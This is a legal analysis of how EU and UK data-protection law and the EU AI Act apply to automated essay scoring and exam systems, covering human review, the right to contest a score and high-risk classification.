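Banks and universities often act on scores that another organisation produced. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, rates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ, SCHUFA described its scoring method only in general terms. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

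The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed. It held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, people could be left unprotected, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say its own staff had made the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would risk "circumventing Article 22". The court relied on a German court's account that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

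The judgment also made Article 22 stricter. The court read it as a prohibition in principle, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows. An organisation must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions even if nobody objects.

The court ruled only on credit scores, so applying its ruling to exams is an inference. Suppose a university requires a score of 120 on an English test that an engine scores by itself. An applicant gets 115, and an admissions officer sends a rejection. If the university rejects 995 of every 1,000 applicants below 120, the test score works much like SCHUFA's credit score, and the testing company has arguably made the decision. If officers consider other evidence of the applicants' English and admit 300 of the 1,000, the university relies on the score much less. The university also rejects many applicants with 130, but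 this makes no difference, since a good credit score doesn't guarantee a loan either.

Article 22 is not limited to predictions, so a testing company could not escape it just by arguing that an essay score measures what a candidate has just written, whereas a credit score predicts behaviour. A retake may also come too late for that year's admissions, which would weaken any argument that candidates can take the test again.

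The company would have a better defence if it could show that universities use its scores flexibly. According to Verfassungsblog, it is far from obvious that a SCHUFA score is a decision, and the court's answer depended on how lenders used it. Many universities accept tests like Duolingo's, so the same score might be a decision for an applicant to one university and only information for an applicant to another.

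If the inference is right, the testing company needs an exception under Article 22, and if it relies on a contract or consent, it has to offer human intervention. Duolingo's rule that nobody can appeal a certified score would then be hard to reconcile with the article.

### The UK's test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026, as Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

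The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). A UK testing company can therefore usually let an engine make the decision if it offers those safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive information, such as details of someone's health or religion.

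The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. It doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far they relied on profiling, and it allows ministers to specify by regulation which cases qualify.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from March 31, lists access to education, including "awarding grades", among the areas where a decision may have a significant effect. Under the draft, a reviewer should have the authority and discretion to change the decision, and the training and qualifications to understand how the system works and where it fails. They should take into account the data behind the decision, and the review has to come before the decision takes effect. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, and the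 organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The guidance excludes several practices that testing companies call human oversight. Designing or building a system is not enough, so writing the rubric or scoring the training essays presumably isn't either. Spot checks are insufficient because nobody reviews the decisions outside the sample. The same reasoning applies to essays routed only to the engine.

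A system does not count as making a decision when it applies a simple rule that people set in advance. This probably includes machine marking of multiple-choice answers against a key, which Ofqual also excludes from its rule.

Whether a decision is solely automated is less clear when people score part of an exam. Suppose an engine scores four of a candidate's five answers and an examiner scores the fifth. If each score is a separate decision, four of them are solely automated. If the decision is the overall result, a person has influenced it, but only through a fifth of the marks. The ICO wants the review to have an "actual impact on the outcome" but does not specify how large an impact.

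An examiner who confirms the engine's scores is another difficult case. A programme can meet the criteria for authority, training and timing on paper. Duolingo's proctors seem to meet these criteria, yet they initially upheld half of the false warnings in the company's experiment. The criteria also set no minimum time for a review, but an examiner who has 20 seconds for a two-page essay can hardly take into account the relevant data, which is the essay itself.

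The regulator addressed rubber-stamping more directly in an earlier blog post. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), decisions may effectively count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they have "genuinely assessed" its output. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, so evidence of genuine assessment is the more useful test. A programme could provide that evidence by recording each examiner's score before showing them the AI's, or by measuring how many deliberately planted errors its examiners catch.

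The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not final yet. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising published on November 13, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". According to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so examples from marking would help.

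### The right to contest a machine's score

The UK rules distinguish human *involvement*, which takes place before a decision, from human *intervention*, which a person can request afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that an organisation that makes a significant, solely automated decision must give the person information about it and let them comment on it, obtain a human review and contest the result. The reviewer must be able to change the decision and should consider any new evidence the person provides.

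If only an engine has scored a candidate's essay, this should mean that a trained person reads the essay and can change the score. A random read-behind is no substitute, because the candidate cannot request one. The organisation has to respond within a month, or up to three months in complex cases, which may be too slow for someone with a university deadline. A fee like the $50 that Texas charges for an unsuccessful rescore would probably be unlawful, because organisations generally have to handle data-protection requests for free.

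These rights apply only when the decision is solely automated. If an examiner has meaningfully reviewed the engine's score, the candidate loses this right to a second review, although the exam's own appeals process may still offer one. Programmes therefore have an incentive to describe even a hasty confirmation as meaningful. If regulators accepted that description, a candidate whose score was hastily confirmed would have no legal right to a more careful review.

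The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviews change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. However, as with the Texas rescores, the share of successful requests is not the engine's error rate.

To contest a score, a candidate needs to know something about how the engine produced it. In February 2025, in another credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might help to explain how different data would have changed the result. For an essay, the company might say whether fewer grammar errors would have earned another point. If a language model wrote the explanation, the company would have to check that it was true.

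Candidates in the EU can generally request copies of their exam answers and examiners' comments, because the CJEU ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that both are personal data. UK law exempts the answers from this right, but not the marks or comments, so a UK candidate may have to contest a score without seeing the essay again.

### The AI Act's dates and exemptions

The AI Act imposes its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

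These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, which Euronews (2025) reported would cover systems for evaluating school exams. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties because technical standards and the national bodies that would oversee compliance were late. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the high-risk rules for Annex III uses now apply from December 2, 2027.

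The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Until December 2027, the Act therefore contains little about training people who review an engine's scores.

A system with a listed use is not high-risk under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk. It must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. Such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate, for example, their behaviour or performance at work.

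The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules. They are not binding, and the final version was due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Human oversight is instead one of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Under data-protection law, by contrast, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

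### Three exam systems under the Act

The following classifications are interpretations based on the text of the Act, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| System | Is the use listed? | Does an exemption apply? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine that scores essays | Yes | Probably not | High-risk |
| Tool that flags odd human marks | Probably | Yes, if a person reviews each flag | Not high-risk |
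| Model that drafts questions | Probably not | Perhaps, if it needed one | Not high-risk |

The essay engine is the easiest to classify, because scoring essays evaluates learning outcomes. If a university uses the scores for admission, a second listed use may apply. The classification is the same whether the engine's score is final or an examiner confirms it. The engine may also be profiling candidates, since it uses their writing to judge an ability, in which case no exemption could apply.

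The Act's introduction gives an example very close to the second system, a tool that learns a teacher's usual grading pattern and then flags marks that seem inconsistent with it. Such a tool is exempt as long as its output does not replace or influence the teacher's mark without proper human review. If it corrected odd marks automatically, it would lose the exemption. The provider must also document why the system is exempt and register it in an EU database, although the 2026 amendment simplified registration.

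But a tool that flags odd marks by scoring every essay itself is harder to distinguish from a scoring engine. If the exam board uses the flags to decide which examiners to dismiss, the tool also evaluates people's performance at work, which is a separate high-risk use.

A model that drafts questions probably falls outside Annex III because it does not evaluate anyone, and it may write the questions before there are any candidates. Even if a question and its key were treated as part of the instrument that evaluates learning outcomes, drafting them looks like a preparatory task, provided that people decide which questions to use. The case for calling the system high-risk would be much stronger if it wrote and scored questions during the exam, adjusting their difficulty to each candidate's earlier answers.

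Drafting questions does not normally use candidates' personal data either, so Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply to it. If an exam in the EU used ChatGPT to draft questions, as the California bar exam did, neither law would probably require a subject expert to check them. Yet a wrong answer key harms every candidate who answers correctly, while a faulty essay score usually harms one person. The lawmakers' choice makes sense if they aim to control how AI judges individuals, but it leaves the quality of questions to professional standards and the exam's own rules.

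### What the oversight duties require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system performs.

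These duties do not require a person to review every score. Suppose an engine scores 100,000 essays while trained staff watch the statistics, reread 2,000 essays and can stop the engine if something looks wrong. That could satisfy the duty of human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act, if it suits the risk. But under the ICO's draft guidance, the other 98,000 scores would have no meaningful human involvement, so the programme could still be making solely automated decisions.

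Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation if they are seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system. This right may not help many university applicants, because only the organisation that uses the AI system has to give the explanation. A university that only receives a score may not be using the system in the legal sense, and the testing company may deny that it made a decision. The CJEU closed nearly the same gap in SCHUFA, and a court could close this one in the same way.

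Some critics doubt that oversight duties can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The requirement may then make matters worse, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets its owners blame the reviewer. Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

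The experiments on markers and proctors support much of this criticism. The duty on automation bias looks especially weak, because a programme might try to meet it with an hour of training and never measure whether its examiners catch more errors afterwards.

Defenders of human review usually argue that people do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a person in an automated process may also be there to take responsibility, justify the result or treat those affected with respect. They want the law to specify which of these roles the person is meant to fill. An examiner who misses many of a scoring engine's mistakes can still listen to a candidate's complaint, reread the essay and explain the mark. From the complaint, the examiner also learns why the candidate thinks the score is wrong, which no routine review would reveal.

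This is a good argument for a right to human review after the result, but it does not justify relying on people to find the errors beforehand. It is also fair to hold reviewers responsible only if they had enough time and authority to act differently. Article 26 helps by making the organisation responsible for ensuring that reviewers are competent and supported. Regulators could go further by reading "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring a programme to show what share of seeded errors its reviewers catch.
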